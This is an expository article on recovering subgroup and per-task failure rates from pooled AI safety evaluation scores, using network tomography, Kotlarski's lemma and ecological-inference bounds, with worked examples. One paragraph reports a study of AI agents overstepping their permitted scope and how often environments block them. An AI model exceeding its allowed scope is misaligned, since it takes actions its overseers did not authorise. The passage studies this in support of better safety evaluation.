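# Can per-task failure rates be recovered from pooled AI safety results?

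## What a pooled pass rate contains and what one might recover from it

AI developers test their models for safety before release by giving them a large set of prompts or assignments, called *tasks*. A model passes a task when it behaves as the designers of the test wanted, for instance by refusing to write a phishing email. Outsiders often see only the *pooled pass rate*, the share of all tasks in the set that the model passed. The *pooled failure rate* is one minus the pooled pass rate. A set usually mixes tasks from several *subgroups*, such as harm categories or languages, and a model that rarely fails overall may fail often in one of them. Whether a reader can work out the failure rates of subgroups or single tasks from the pooled figures alone depends on how much information about them remains after averaging. Statisticians have studied versions of this problem for decades in other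 fields.

### The pooled rate as a weighted sum

Write p_k for the failure rate of subgroup k, and w_k for its *mixture weight*, the fraction of the set that its tasks make up. The pooled failure rate y is then

y = Σ w_k p_k,

where the sum runs over all subgroups and the weights add up to one. The same formula holds for pass rates.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1System Card* (2025) reports an overall rate of 98.76% for harmless responses to requests that broke the company's usage policy. It also gives the rate in two settings, 98.45% with standard thinking and 99.06% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Weighted equally, the two rates average 98.755%, which agrees with the overall figure. A reader who had only the overall figure and the weights could not recover the two rates, because other pairs, such as 97.52% and 100%, also average 98.76%. Each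 of the two rates is itself pooled, because the requests covered many areas of the usage policy.

The weights reflect somebody's choice of what to include and how to count it. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to average scores because item-level data is missing for many benchmarks (standard test sets). Arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty effectively doubles its weight in the fit without changing any answers.

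Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe response on one run and an unsafe one on the next. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) therefore assigns each prompt its own probability of failure on a single run, under a fixed model, fixed settings and a fixed method of judging. A subgroup's failure rate is the average of these probabilities over its tasks, and the share of tasks that fail in any one run varies around that average.

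Evaluators have finer data when they run a test, but they routinely discard it once they have computed the aggregate, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. They describe the usual format as just a model, a benchmark and a score, although almost every benchmark in current use has internal divisions. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives even less for certain internal safety results, reporting only the change from the previous model.

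An average score can barely change while results on individual items change much more. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median change in the average score was 0.68 percentage points, while the median change in individual items, ignoring direction, was 6.78 points. The average moved less because gains on some items cancelled losses on others. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes that evaluators publish a second number beside the average, showing how well the average represents performance across a benchmark's subdomains. Readers could tell from this number that performance is uneven, but not where it is weak.

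### Several scores, and the resemblance to a network

A developer may publish more than one pooled score, and the same subgroup may enter several of them. Collect the published scores in a list Y and the hidden subgroup quantities in a list X. The *design matrix* A is a table with one row for each score and one column for each subgroup, and each entry is the weight with which that subgroup enters that score. All the published scores then fit in one equation:

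Y = AX.

The same equation underlies *network tomography*, a branch of statistics that infers the hidden behaviour of a computer network from measurements that are easy to take. According to *Network Tomography* (Lawrence, Michailidis and colleagues, 2005), the statistician Yehuda Vardi introduced the term in 1996. Vardi wanted to know how much traffic flowed from each node to every other node, but had only a count of the packets passing through each node. The matrix A, here called the routing matrix, records which flows pass through which node. As a network grows, the unknown flows quickly outnumber the counts. A network of ten nodes has 90 possible flows and only ten counts.

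*Network Tomography* (Chen, Cao and Bu, 2018) gives a smaller example with packet delays. A packet crosses one shared link, a router copies it, and the copies travel over separate links to two receivers. The delay is X₁ on the shared link and X₂ and X₃ on the separate links, but the receivers record only the total delays, Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₁ + X₃.

A fixed mixture of tasks works like a fixed network route. While the route stays the same, the shared link's delay counts toward both totals for every packet, and each separate link's delay counts toward only one. Likewise, while a developer keeps the same tasks in the same suites, each subgroup's failures count toward the same pooled scores with the same weights. Repeating the evaluation therefore produces new values of Y but no new rows of A. A benchmark is more stable in this respect than the Internet, where, as Lawrence and colleagues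 note, routes change every few hours and a flow may split over several paths. Multiplying each pooled failure rate by the number of tasks converts it to a count of failures, which removes the weights and leaves a matrix of zeros and ones, like the delay matrix.

The two literatures have nevertheless developed separately. Tomography research still concerns computer networks, as in *PLATONT* (2025), a machine-learning method that builds on the same line of work. In AI testing, the word "tomography" appears in *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), which tests a classifier under one or two distortions at a time, such as blur and brightness, and trains a second model to predict its performance under three or four. Its data come from its own tests, so it has no published total to break down. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) is closer to the problem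 here. It studies what one can learn about the true share of, say, toxic texts when language models with unknown errors supply the labels. It uses tools from econometrics, and its unknowns are the true labels. No published work appears to apply the tomography theorems to AI evaluation reports, so the calculations that combine the two subjects, beginning with the next one, are illustrations.

### Two suites that share a group

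Suppose that suite A holds groups 1 and 2, that suite B holds groups 1 and 3, and that each group has 100 tasks. The developer runs group 1 once and counts its results in both suites. The published pass rates are 94% for suite A and 95.5% for suite B, which means 12 failures out of 200 tasks and 9 out of 200. With X₁, X₂ and X₃ for the number of failures in each group,

X₁ + X₂ = 12
X₁ + X₃ = 9.

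This is the packet with two receivers again, with failures in place of delays. If group 1 had t failures, group 2 had 12 − t and group 3 had 9 − t. No count can be negative, so t runs from 0 to 9, and exactly ten whole-number solutions fit the published figures:

| Failures in | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (t) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
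| Group 2 (12 − t) | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Group 3 (9 − t) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each step to the right adds one failure to group 1 and removes one from each of the other groups, so both totals stay the same. Group 1 may have no failures, or it may account for every failure in suite B. But group 2 has three more failures than group 3 in every column, so the totals do determine that difference. The ambiguity is far greater for individual tasks, because more than 10²⁷ different sets of failing tasks would produce the same two totals.

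The two equations share an unknown only because both suites use the same run of group 1. If the developer had tested group 1 separately for each suite, there might have been five failures in one run and three in the other.

### Three meanings of "failure distribution"

Someone who wants the per-task failure distribution behind a pooled score could be after any of three things.

One thing we might recover is a set of *labelled failure rates*, the rates for named tasks or subgroups. A hospital that plans to use a model in Portuguese wants the rate for Portuguese and can't use a rate for an unnamed language. In the two-suite example, the ten columns do not determine the labelled rates.

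Another is the *unlabelled distribution*, the histogram of failure rates across tasks with the names removed. A pooled failure rate of 6% across 100 tasks could mean that every task fails on 6% of runs, or that six tasks always fail and the other 94 never do, and these two cases call for different repairs. Real models' failures can be far from evenly spread. Broadwater and Broadwater gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, each of 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench five times, and 7.50% of the responses were unsafe. If every prompt had carried the same risk, about 1,840 of them should have produced at least one unsafe response, but only 771 did. In a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, equal risk should have led practically every prompt to produce an unsafe response at least once, but 4,140 never did.

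The remaining meaning is the distribution of a whole subgroup's failure count over many replicates. A *replicate* is one complete repetition of the evaluation, which gives a fresh value of every pooled score. If six of 100 tasks always fail and the rest always pass, the count is six every time. If all 100 tasks fail independently on 6% of runs, the count still averages six, but its standard deviation is about 2.4, so counts of four or eight are common. Network tomography aims to recover this kind of distribution for the delay on a network link.

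Whether recovery is possible depends on which of these one wants, and recovering one does not necessarily recover the others. Even a perfect histogram does not identify the tasks with high failure rates. The full distribution of group 1's count would give its mean, and therefore the group's labelled failure rate. But the tomography theorems determine such distributions only up to an unknown shift along the number line, so the mean remains unknown.

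### Unlimited data and limited data

Suppose two people weigh themselves together on a slightly erratic scale. If they average a hundred readings, they learn their combined weight precisely, but they still don't know how it divides between them, and more readings would not help. If one of them steps off, a single reading is enough to estimate roughly what each person weighs.

The noise in the readings is a problem of *estimation*, or how close one can get with a finite amount of data, while the division between the two people is a problem of *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely, regardless of how much data one would need to learn that distribution. Lewbel (2018) notes in *The Identification Zoo* that identification logically comes before estimation, because no method can converge on a value that even unlimited data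 do not determine. Manski (1992) concludes in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* that a larger sample sharpens the inferences one can already make but does not permit new kinds of inference. Those require a different sort of measurement or more knowledge about the population.

Both problems occur in AI evaluation, and they are easy to confuse. A prompt with a 2% chance of failure passes five runs in a row about nine times in ten, so an evaluator who runs it five times will probably miss the risk. This is an estimation problem, and more runs fix it. Over 150 runs, the chance of seeing no failure drops to about 5%. The extra runs help the evaluator, who sees the result for each prompt, but a reader who sees only the pooled rate learns almost nothing from them. In the AIR-Bench experiment, the number of prompts seen to fail rose from 771 in the shallow run to 1,554 in the deep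 one, while the pooled failure rate went from 7.50% to 7.54%.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes a different identifiability problem. The chance that an AI agent oversteps its permitted scope on a given attempt is the chance that it tries to, multiplied by the chance that the environment lets it succeed. A 10% rate could therefore come from an agent that often tries but is usually blocked, or from one that tries 10% of the time and is never blocked. None of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited reported every field needed to estimate the full process from published evidence.

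Manski stresses that one may be able to bound a value without learning it exactly, in which case the value is *partially identified*. For example, neither person on the scale can weigh more than the total, and group 1 in the two-suite example has at most nine failures. If the developer publishes replicates, they may also help narrow down the ten columns, because the two totals tend to rise and fall together as group 1 has bad and good runs. A single pair of totals cannot show this joint movement.

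How much one can recover depends on the available data and on what one assumes. According to the theorems of network tomography, many replicates of overlapping scores reveal the shape of each subgroup's failure distribution if the subgroups fail independently of one another. Without such assumptions, the published totals and group sizes confine each labelled failure rate to a range, which may be narrow or too wide to be useful. Repeated attempts at every task can reveal how failure rates are spread across tasks, even if the tasks are unlabelled. Reports that combine the same subgroups in different proportions can supply enough separate equations to solve for the labelled rates themselves, as long as those rates stay the same across reports.

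## The case that failure distributions can be recovered: network tomography

In the two-suite example, one pair of totals left ten ways to divide the failures among three groups. Network tomography narrows such possibilities by measuring the same totals repeatedly and using how they rise and fall together as extra data.

Vardi (1996) showed that the extra data can be enough to recover the average size of every flow. The proof assumes that the flows are independent and that each follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of events that occur independently at a steady average rate. The variance of a Poisson count (its average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean, so working out a flow's variance also gives its average size. The network must also meet a weak condition, restated in Hazelton's *Network Tomography for Integer-Valued Traffic* (2015): every flow must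 enter at least one total, and no two flows may enter exactly the same totals.

### Two suites over many replicates

Groups 1, 2 and 3 each contain 100 tasks, and both suites share group 1. Suppose that each task fails on 4% of runs in group 1, 8% in group 2 and 5% in group 3. The suites then average 12 and 9 failures, the same totals as before. Suppose also that all tasks fail independently, and that the developer publishes both totals for many replicates.

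The number of failures among n independent tasks with the same failure rate p has variance np(1 − p). That gives 3.84 for group 1, 7.36 for group 2 and 4.75 for group 3. A reader can't observe these variances directly, but can observe the variance of each total and the covariance of the two totals, which measures how strongly they move together. Variances of independent counts add up. Groups 2 and 3 each affect only one total, so the covariance comes entirely from group 1:

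Var(Y₁) = Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) = 11.20
Var(Y₂) = Var(X₁) + Var(X₃) = 8.59
Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Var(X₁) = 3.84.

Singhal and Michailidis introduce the subject with equations of this form in *Identifiability of flow distributions from link measurements with applications to computer networks* (2007). The average totals gave two equations for three unknowns, but here we have three equations for three unknowns and can solve them by subtraction.

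The reader still has to convert the variance to a failure rate. If the tasks in group 1 are all alike, then 100p(1 − p) = 3.84, so p is either 4% or 96%, and an average of 12 failures in suite A rules out 96%. Subtracting group 1's four failures from the average totals leaves eight for group 2 and five for group 3. Treating the counts as Poisson, as Vardi did, would give group 1 a mean equal to its variance, 3.84 failures, which is nearly right because the failure rate is low.

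However, tasks can have different failure rates, as the AIR-Bench runs showed. If 16 tasks in group 1 failed on 40% of runs and the other 84 never failed, the group's variance would still be 3.84, but it would average 6.4 failures per run.

The average totals help here. For a given average failure rate, a group of independent tasks varies most when its tasks are alike, because

Var(X) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²,

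where p̄ is the average rate and pᵢ the rate of task i. A variance of 3.84 therefore requires an average of at least four failures in group 1, and a variance of 7.36 requires at least eight in group 2. In the original example the two groups average 12 failures between them, so each must be exactly at its minimum. The reader can conclude that the tasks are alike without having assumed it. With the 16 risky tasks in group 1, suite A would average 14.4 failures instead, and the same reasoning would place group 1's rate between 4% and 6.4%.

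### Looser links between mean and variance

Real traffic often varies more than a Poisson model allows, so Cao, Davis and colleagues used a looser assumption in *Method for estimating the traffic matrix of a communication network*, a patent that contains the text of their 2000 research paper. They gave each flow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance φμᶜ, where φ is an unknown scale that the method estimates and c is a power typically between 1 and 2. The variances are identifiable from the totals, and the means can be calculated from them using the power relation.

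They tried the method on a router at Lucent Technologies with four links, estimating 16 flows from eight counts. Special software on the router also measured the flows directly, and the estimates agreed well with these measurements. But the method's accuracy depends on the assumed relation between the flows' means and variances. Singhal and Michailidis report that models of this type, with variances proportional to means, have not been accurate enough for large high-speed networks.

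For failure counts, the assumption that all tasks in a group are alike ties the variance to the mean, as the power relation does. This assumption may be wrong.

### The two-sum lemma

Chen and colleagues studied what the totals determine without assuming any particular family of distributions. Their basic result covers two totals that share a part, Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₁ + X₃, where X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent. They proved that the joint distribution of Y₁ and Y₂ determines the distribution of each part up to a shift.

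The proof uses *characteristic functions*. The characteristic function of a random quantity X is

φ(t) = E[e^(itX)],

where E denotes the average over the distribution of X, t is any real number and i is the square root of −1. Two quantities with the same characteristic function have the same distribution. And the characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of their characteristic functions, which makes sums easy to handle.

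Write φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ for the characteristic functions of the three parts. The joint characteristic function of the two totals is the average of e^(i(tY₁ + sY₂)), where t and s can vary separately. Since tY₁ + sY₂ = (t + s)X₁ + tX₂ + sX₃, independence lets it factorise:

E[e^(i(tY₁ + sY₂))] = φ₁(t + s) φ₂(t) φ₃(s).

Now suppose that a rival set of independent parts, with characteristic functions ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃, produces exactly the same joint distribution of totals. Then

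φ₁(t + s) φ₂(t) φ₃(s) = ψ₁(t + s) ψ₂(t) ψ₃(s).

Let g₁(t) be the logarithm of the ratio φ₁(t)/ψ₁(t), and define g₂ and g₃ in the same way. Every characteristic function is continuous and equals 1 at t = 0, so these logarithms exist near zero, and each equals 0 at t = 0. Taking logarithms of the equation gives

g₁(t + s) + g₂(t) + g₃(s) = 0.

Setting s = 0 shows that g₂(t) = −g₁(t), and setting t = 0 shows that g₃(s) = −g₁(s). Substituting both back into the equation leaves

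g₁(t + s) = g₁(t) + g₁(s).

The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through the origin, so g₁(t) = ct for some constant c. Because the parts are real numbers, reversing the sign of t turns a characteristic function into its complex conjugate, and this forces c to be imaginary. Write it as ib, with b real. Then

φ₁(t) = e^(ibt) ψ₁(t),

which is the characteristic function of the rival's first part plus the constant b. In the same way, the second and third parts equal the rival's parts minus b.

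Any two explanations of the same totals therefore differ only by a constant, b, which is added to X₁ and subtracted from X₂ and X₃. The variance, the asymmetry and every other feature of each distribution's shape are the same in both. Failure counts are whole numbers, so b must be too. Changing b by one is equivalent to moving one column along the earlier table of ten solutions.

The lemma is older than network tomography. Feldman (2024), in *On the Li-Zheng theorem*, traces it to the mathematician I. Kotlarski and notes that economists use it widely. *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* (2025) describes their typical application, in which X₁ is a quantity measured twice and X₂ and X₃ are the measurement errors. Economists usually remove the shift by assuming that one of the errors averages zero, but nobody can assume that group 2 averages zero failures.

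### When the lemma fails

The argument above works near t = 0, and extending it to all values of t requires a further condition. Chen and colleagues require that each part has a finite mean, and that either every characteristic function is analytic or none is ever zero. A characteristic function is analytic, roughly, when the distribution has moments of every order and these do not grow too fast.

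Their appendix shows how the lemma can fail when neither alternative holds. In the example, X₂ and X₃ both have the characteristic function 1 − |t| for t between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. One version of X₁ has a characteristic function that equals e^(−|t|) up to |t| = 2, then falls in a straight line to zero at |t| = 3. The other equals e^(−|t|) up to |t| = 3 and reaches zero at |t| = 4, so the two versions have different distributions. The joint characteristic function of the totals is φ₁(t + s) φ₂(t) φ₃(s), which is zero unless t and s both lie between −1 and 1. Then t + s lies between −2 and 2, where the two versions of φ₁ agree, so the totals have the same joint distribution under both.

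This cannot happen with failure counts. A group of 100 tasks has between 0 and 100 failures, and every bounded distribution has an analytic characteristic function. The alternative condition usually holds as well. A task that fails on 30% of runs has the characteristic function 0.7 + 0.3e^(it), whose absolute value never drops below 0.4. When tasks fail independently, a zero can arise only if some task fails on exactly half its runs. *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* therefore goes too far in stating that the condition excludes every discrete distribution with finitely many values.

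### More suites and more groups

To extend the lemma, Chen and colleagues apply it to every pair of totals. If one multiplies two rows of the zero-one design matrix A entry by entry, the result has a 1 only for the groups that the two totals share. By the lemma, the distribution of this shared part is identifiable up to a shift. Stacking the original rows and all the pairwise products gives a taller matrix, B. For the two suites it looks like this:

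| Row of B | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Suite B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared by A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Logarithms turn products of characteristic functions into sums, so each row of B gives a linear equation in the logarithms of the groups' characteristic functions. These equations have a unique solution if B has *full column rank*, meaning no column is a weighted sum of the others. By their Theorem 2, the distribution of every group is then identifiable up to a shift, and the shifts must leave the average totals unchanged.

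The matrix above has full column rank. But two groups that always enter the same suites have identical columns, so no amount of replication can separate them, and tomography treats them as one group. For the same reason, labelled rates can't be recovered for individual tasks that always appear together in the same scores.

Theorem 2 sometimes requires more than distinct columns. With three suites, a group can be in any one, any two, or all three, which makes seven patterns of membership. With one group for each pattern, the columns of A all differ, and Vardi's theorem would identify all seven means if the counts were Poisson. But B has only six rows, three for the suites and three for the pairs, so its rank can't be seven. Cao and colleagues proved that, under their normal model, the traffic is identifiable exactly when B has full column rank. Chen and colleagues conjectured that Vardi's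 weaker condition still determines everything except the means and variances when the characteristic functions are analytic.

A theorem by Székely and Rao (2000), in *Identifiability of distributions of independent random variables by linear combinations and moments*, gives the limit on the number of hidden quantities. The s-th moment of X is the average of Xˢ, so the first moment is the mean, and the first two together give the variance. Suppose that one knows the first m moments of each of n independent quantities, and observes k weighted sums of them. Apart from trivial exceptions, the joint distribution of the sums determines all n distributions if and only if

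n ≤ C(k + m, m + 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Weighted sums (k) | Known moments of each quantity (m) | Calculation | Largest number of quantities (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | C(8, 5) | 56 |
| 4 | 1 | C(5, 2) | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | C(3, 2) | 3 |
| 1 | any number | C(m + 1, m + 1) | 1 |

Four scores published in a safety report could thus separate 56 subgroups, but only if the reader already knew four moments for each subgroup. The first moment gives the subgroup's labelled failure rate, which is what most readers want to find out. Separating 56 subgroups also requires scores that weight them in many different proportions. If each subgroup is simply in or out of each suite, four suites allow only 15 patterns of membership.

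The rows with one known moment are consistent with the earlier results. Ten matches the number of rows in B for four suites, and three matches the number of groups in the two-suite example. Chen and colleagues don't assume known means, so they recover the distributions only up to a shift.

The last row covers the most common kind of report, which has a single pooled score. The distribution of that score could not in general separate two subgroups, even if one knew many moments of each. Balabdaoui, Slawski and Steffani (2025), in *Identifiability in Unlinked Linear Regression*, point out a similar obstacle in a related problem, which is that sums of independent Poisson counts are themselves Poisson. Two groups that average four and eight failures give a Poisson total with a mean of 12, and so do two groups that average five and seven.

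Extra assumptions can raise the limit. Rao (1971), in *Characterization of probability laws by linear functions*, studied how to recover independent quantities from a smaller number of weighted sums. Feldman quotes a theorem of Rao's that two sums of n such quantities determine each quantity's characteristic function up to a factor e^(P(t)), where P is a polynomial of degree at most n − 2. With three quantities, P is linear, which gives the familiar shift. With four, P can be quadratic, so the variances are also undetermined.

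The Li–Zheng theorem, for which Feldman gives a simpler proof, closes that gap by assuming that two of the four quantities have the same distribution. In an evaluation, two scores would share two groups with the same distribution, and each score would also have a group of its own. All four distributions are then identifiable up to a shift. The theorem's conditions on the weights always hold when every weight is positive, as in a pooled score.

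### How well estimation works in simulations

Chen and colleagues tested whether a realistic amount of data is enough. Their first experiment simulated packets travelling from one source to four receivers over a network of seven links. The estimation methods were given only the total delay to each receiver. Each link's delay was a whole number from 0 to 5, with probabilities that the researchers chose at random. They generated 500 measurements and repeated the experiment 100 times. All the methods they reported gave reasonably accurate distributions for the links. Maximum likelihood, a standard method that becomes very slow in large networks, had the smallest median error. The median errors of their two faster methods, which use characteristic functions, were 50% and 22% higher.

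The next test was harder because the links' average delays ranged from 1 to 20. With 2,000 measurements, the estimates were almost identical to the true distributions when the method adapted its level of detail to each link.

The most realistic test used recordings of Internet traffic on a simulated tree with eight receivers. Average delays on its links differed by a factor of 40, and the researchers estimated each link's delay distribution from 1,800 measurements of total delays. Averaged over all links, the gap between the estimated and true quantiles was about 6.5% of the standard deviation of the link's delay. The estimates were least accurate for the link with the smallest average delay, but the error there was still small. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent of that link would be a group that rarely fails and is counted in the same totals as groups that fail often.

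These results are good given that the hidden quantities outnumber the totals, but the conditions were favourable. The recordings came from different sites, so the simulation hardly tested what happens when links slow down together. The models also fixed the minimum delay at zero, which removes the shift.

### Groups that fail together

The estimate in the two-suite example depends heavily on independence. If each pair of groups had a covariance of 1, a correlation of only about 0.2, the covariance of the two totals would rise from 3.84 to 6.84. A reader who assumed independence would then conclude that group 1 fails at least 7.4% of the time instead of 4%.

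Singhal and Michailidis show that tomography can work despite some dependence between flows if one knows which flows to expect it in. Traffic from one computer to another tends to rise with traffic in the opposite direction, because the receiver sends back acknowledgements. In one set of recordings, they found a correlation of 0.44 between the numbers of packets in the two directions after removing the effect of earlier traffic. They therefore allow the two flows between a pair of computers to be correlated but assume that different pairs are independent.

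Each pair of forward and return flows adds one unknown covariance, but a large network still has more equations than unknowns. In one of Singhal and Michailidis's examples, a network has ten one-way links and 30 flows. The link totals supply 55 variances and covariances, enough to outnumber the 45 unknowns (30 variances and 15 covariances). Singhal and Michailidis prove that the equations have a unique solution whenever each flow takes the route with the lowest total link weight, the weights are the same in both directions, and the return flow takes the same route backwards. They also extend the result to the other features of a distribution's shape, but not to the means.

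An evaluation might have similar pairs, such as the same harmful requests in two languages. Four suites give ten equations, enough in principle to solve for the nine unknowns of six groups in three correlated pairs. The two-suite example has only three equations, and solving for the variances uses all of them. The reader also has to know in advance which groups are likely to fail together.

### Incomplete records of the replicates

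If a developer publishes a histogram of the totals for each suite without saying which totals came from the same replicate, readers can't calculate the covariance, but a third histogram can take its place. Chen and Cao (2007), in *Network tomography based on 1-D projections*, prove that the separate distributions of Y₁, Y₂ and Y₁ + aY₂ are enough to identify the three parts up to a shift, for any a other than 0 and −1. The simplest choice is a = 1, which gives the sum of the two totals. In the example, that sum has a variance of 27.47. Subtracting the variances of the two totals, 11.20 and 8.59, leaves 7.68, which is twice the missing covariance. Their proof does similar calculations for asymmetry and all the higher features of the shape.

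*Generalized Network Tomography* (Thoppe, 2012) uses only the separate distributions of the original totals, but makes stronger assumptions. The method approximates each link's delay by a combination of exponential distributions with known rates. From the distribution of each total, it recovers an unordered list of the delay distributions of the links that make up that total. If the same delay distribution appears in the lists for two totals, it must belong to a link that they share. This inference requires every link to have a different delay distribution.

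A similar argument works for failure counts if all tasks fail independently. If Y is a suite's total number of failures, the average of z^Y is a polynomial in z with one factor, 1 − pᵢ + pᵢz, for each task's failure rate pᵢ, so factorising it gives a list of those rates. Suite A's list would contain a hundred rates of 4% and a hundred of 8%, and suite B's a hundred of 4% and a hundred of 5%, so the shared group must be the one with 4%. This would work even if the developer ran group 1 separately for each suite. However, it needs an extremely accurate histogram of Y, and so far more data than estimating a covariance, because small errors in a polynomial with 200 factors can change the factors a great deal.

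Some reports might not give the weights either. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) studies when the distribution of the totals determines the matrix A, even though there are more hidden quantities than totals. The exact condition involves only products of pairs of entries within each column, so it resembles the condition on B. The paper also notes that the hidden values themselves can't be recovered, so a reader who has learned the distribution of group 1's failures still can't tell how many failures the group had in a particular replicate.

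Selective publication causes a different problem. If a developer reports only the two worst of several results, selecting them by rank makes their random errors dependent, so the factorisation behind the two-sum lemma no longer holds. *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem in auctions where researchers see only some of the ranked bids, and gives conditions under which the hidden distributions are still identifiable.

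### The shift, and tasks that always fail

Recovering labelled failure rates requires removing the shift. Vardi's Poisson assumption and the power relation of Cao and colleagues both do this by linking the mean to the variance. In delay tomography, researchers instead use the fact that a packet sometimes finds an empty queue and doesn't wait. If every delay is sometimes zero and never negative, adding a constant to one delay and subtracting it from the others would make some delay negative.

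Hazelton proves a similar result for counts. It requires that the flows are independent, that each can take any whole number from zero upwards, and that Vardi's condition on the columns holds. If observing the flows directly would identify the parameters of their distributions, then observing the totals also identifies them, including the means.

The same reasoning applies to the two suites. If every group sometimes has a replicate with no failures, the only possible shift is zero, and the published totals determine all three labelled rates. Readers can check this premise from the totals, because a total of zero in suite A means that groups 1 and 2 both had no failures, and a total of zero in suite B means the same for groups 1 and 3. But at the failure rates in the example, only about one replicate in 250,000 has no failures in suite A. Hazelton likewise warns that identifying the parameters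 from totals may take an excessively long series of observations.

A single task that always fails defeats this argument, because its group never has a perfect replicate. Suppose each group has 99 tasks with the same rates as before and one special task. In the first case, the special task in group 1 always fails and those in the other two groups never do. In the second, the special task in group 1 never fails and those in the other two groups always do.

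| | Special task fails in group 1 only | Special tasks fail in groups 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures added to suite A in every replicate | 1 | 1 |
| Failures added to suite B in every replicate | 1 | 1 |
| Failure rate of group 1 | 4.96% | 3.96% |
| Failure rate of group 2 | 7.92% | 8.92% |
| Failure rate of group 3 | 4.95% | 5.95% |

The special tasks add the same constant to each total in both cases and contribute nothing to any variance or covariance. The joint distribution of the totals is therefore the same in both cases, so they cannot be distinguished however many replicates are run. Singhal and Michailidis make the general argument that adding constants to the hidden quantities changes none of the totals if the constants cancel out in each one, so the means are not identifiable without further information. They also show that the means become identifiable if what each pair of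 totals has in common can be measured directly. For the two suites, this would mean publishing the failures in group 1.

Tasks that always fail may matter most to a safety team, since anyone who sends such a prompt gets the harmful response on the first attempt. Tomography can account for intermittent failures, but the constant failures are still constrained only by the original two equations with three unknowns. In the extreme case, a model gives the same response to a prompt every time. Each task then either always fails or never does, so the totals stay at 12 and 9 in every replicate, and all ten columns of the original table remain possible.

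## The case that only ranges can be recovered: bounds on subgroup failure rates

Network tomography needs many replicates and groups that fail independently, and even then it may not work if some tasks always fail. Without these assumptions, a reader with a single pooled figure still knows that a subgroup can't have fewer than zero failures or more failures than tasks. Together with the pooled figure, these limits confine each labelled subgroup's failure rate to a range.

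The same problem arises in *ecological inference*, the study of individual behaviour through group totals. Political scientists, for example, know a precinct's racial make-up and how many votes each candidate received there, but the secret ballot hides how each racial group voted. Tam Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, argue that the totals alone support only ranges, and that any method that produces a single number gets its extra precision from assumptions.

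### The interval for one subgroup

Let y be the pooled failure rate, w the weight of the subgroup and p its failure rate, and write q for the failure rate of all the other tasks together. Then

y = wp + (1 − w)q, so p = (y − (1 − w)q) / w.

The reader doesn't know q, but it must lie between 0 and 1. If the other tasks never fail, q is 0 and p takes its highest value, y/w. If they always fail, q is 1 and p takes its lowest value, (y − 1 + w)/w. Since p must also lie between 0 and 1,

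max(0, (y − 1 + w)/w) ≤ p ≤ min(1, y/w).

The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published this interval in 1953. Suppose that a model fails 20 of 2,000 tasks, a pooled failure rate of 1%. The interval then depends on how large the subgroup is:

| Tasks in the subgroup | Weight (w) | Possible failures | Possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0 to 20 | 0% to 100% |
| 200 | 10% | 0 to 20 | 0% to 10% |
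| 1,000 | 50% | 0 to 20 | 0% to 2% |

When the subgroup's share of requests, w, is no larger than the pooled failure rate, y, the subgroup's failure rate could be as high as 100%, because the total number of failures is at least as large as the subgroup. In the Claude Opus 4.1 system card, the overall rate of harmless responses was 98.76%, so the model could have failed on every request about a topic that made up 1.24% or less of the requests.

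The lower bound on a subgroup's failure rate is above zero only if the total number of failures exceeds the number of tasks outside the subgroup. This rarely happens when a model passes nearly every task, but it can happen on a hard test. If a model fails 40% of the tasks in a set and one subgroup makes up 80% of the set, the other tasks can account for at most half of the failures. The subgroup's failure rate must then be between 25% and 50%.

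Tam Cho and Manski reproduce Duncan and Davis's example, which used figures for employed women in Chicago in 1940. Of these women, 6.7% were nonwhite and 8.2% worked in domestic service. From these totals alone, the share of nonwhite women in domestic service could be anything from 0% to 100%. The totals are more informative about white women, the much larger group. There were 6,073 more domestic workers than nonwhite women, so at least 6,073 domestic workers were white, and the share of white women in domestic service had to be between 1.6% and 8.8%.

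No cleverer calculation can shrink these intervals without further information. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves the equivalent result for data averaged over geographical zones, by constructing a set of individual outcomes for every value in the range. In the notation used here, the width of the interval is

min(y, w, 1 − y, 1 − w) / w.

With a finite number of tasks, the only further restriction is that the number of failures must be whole.

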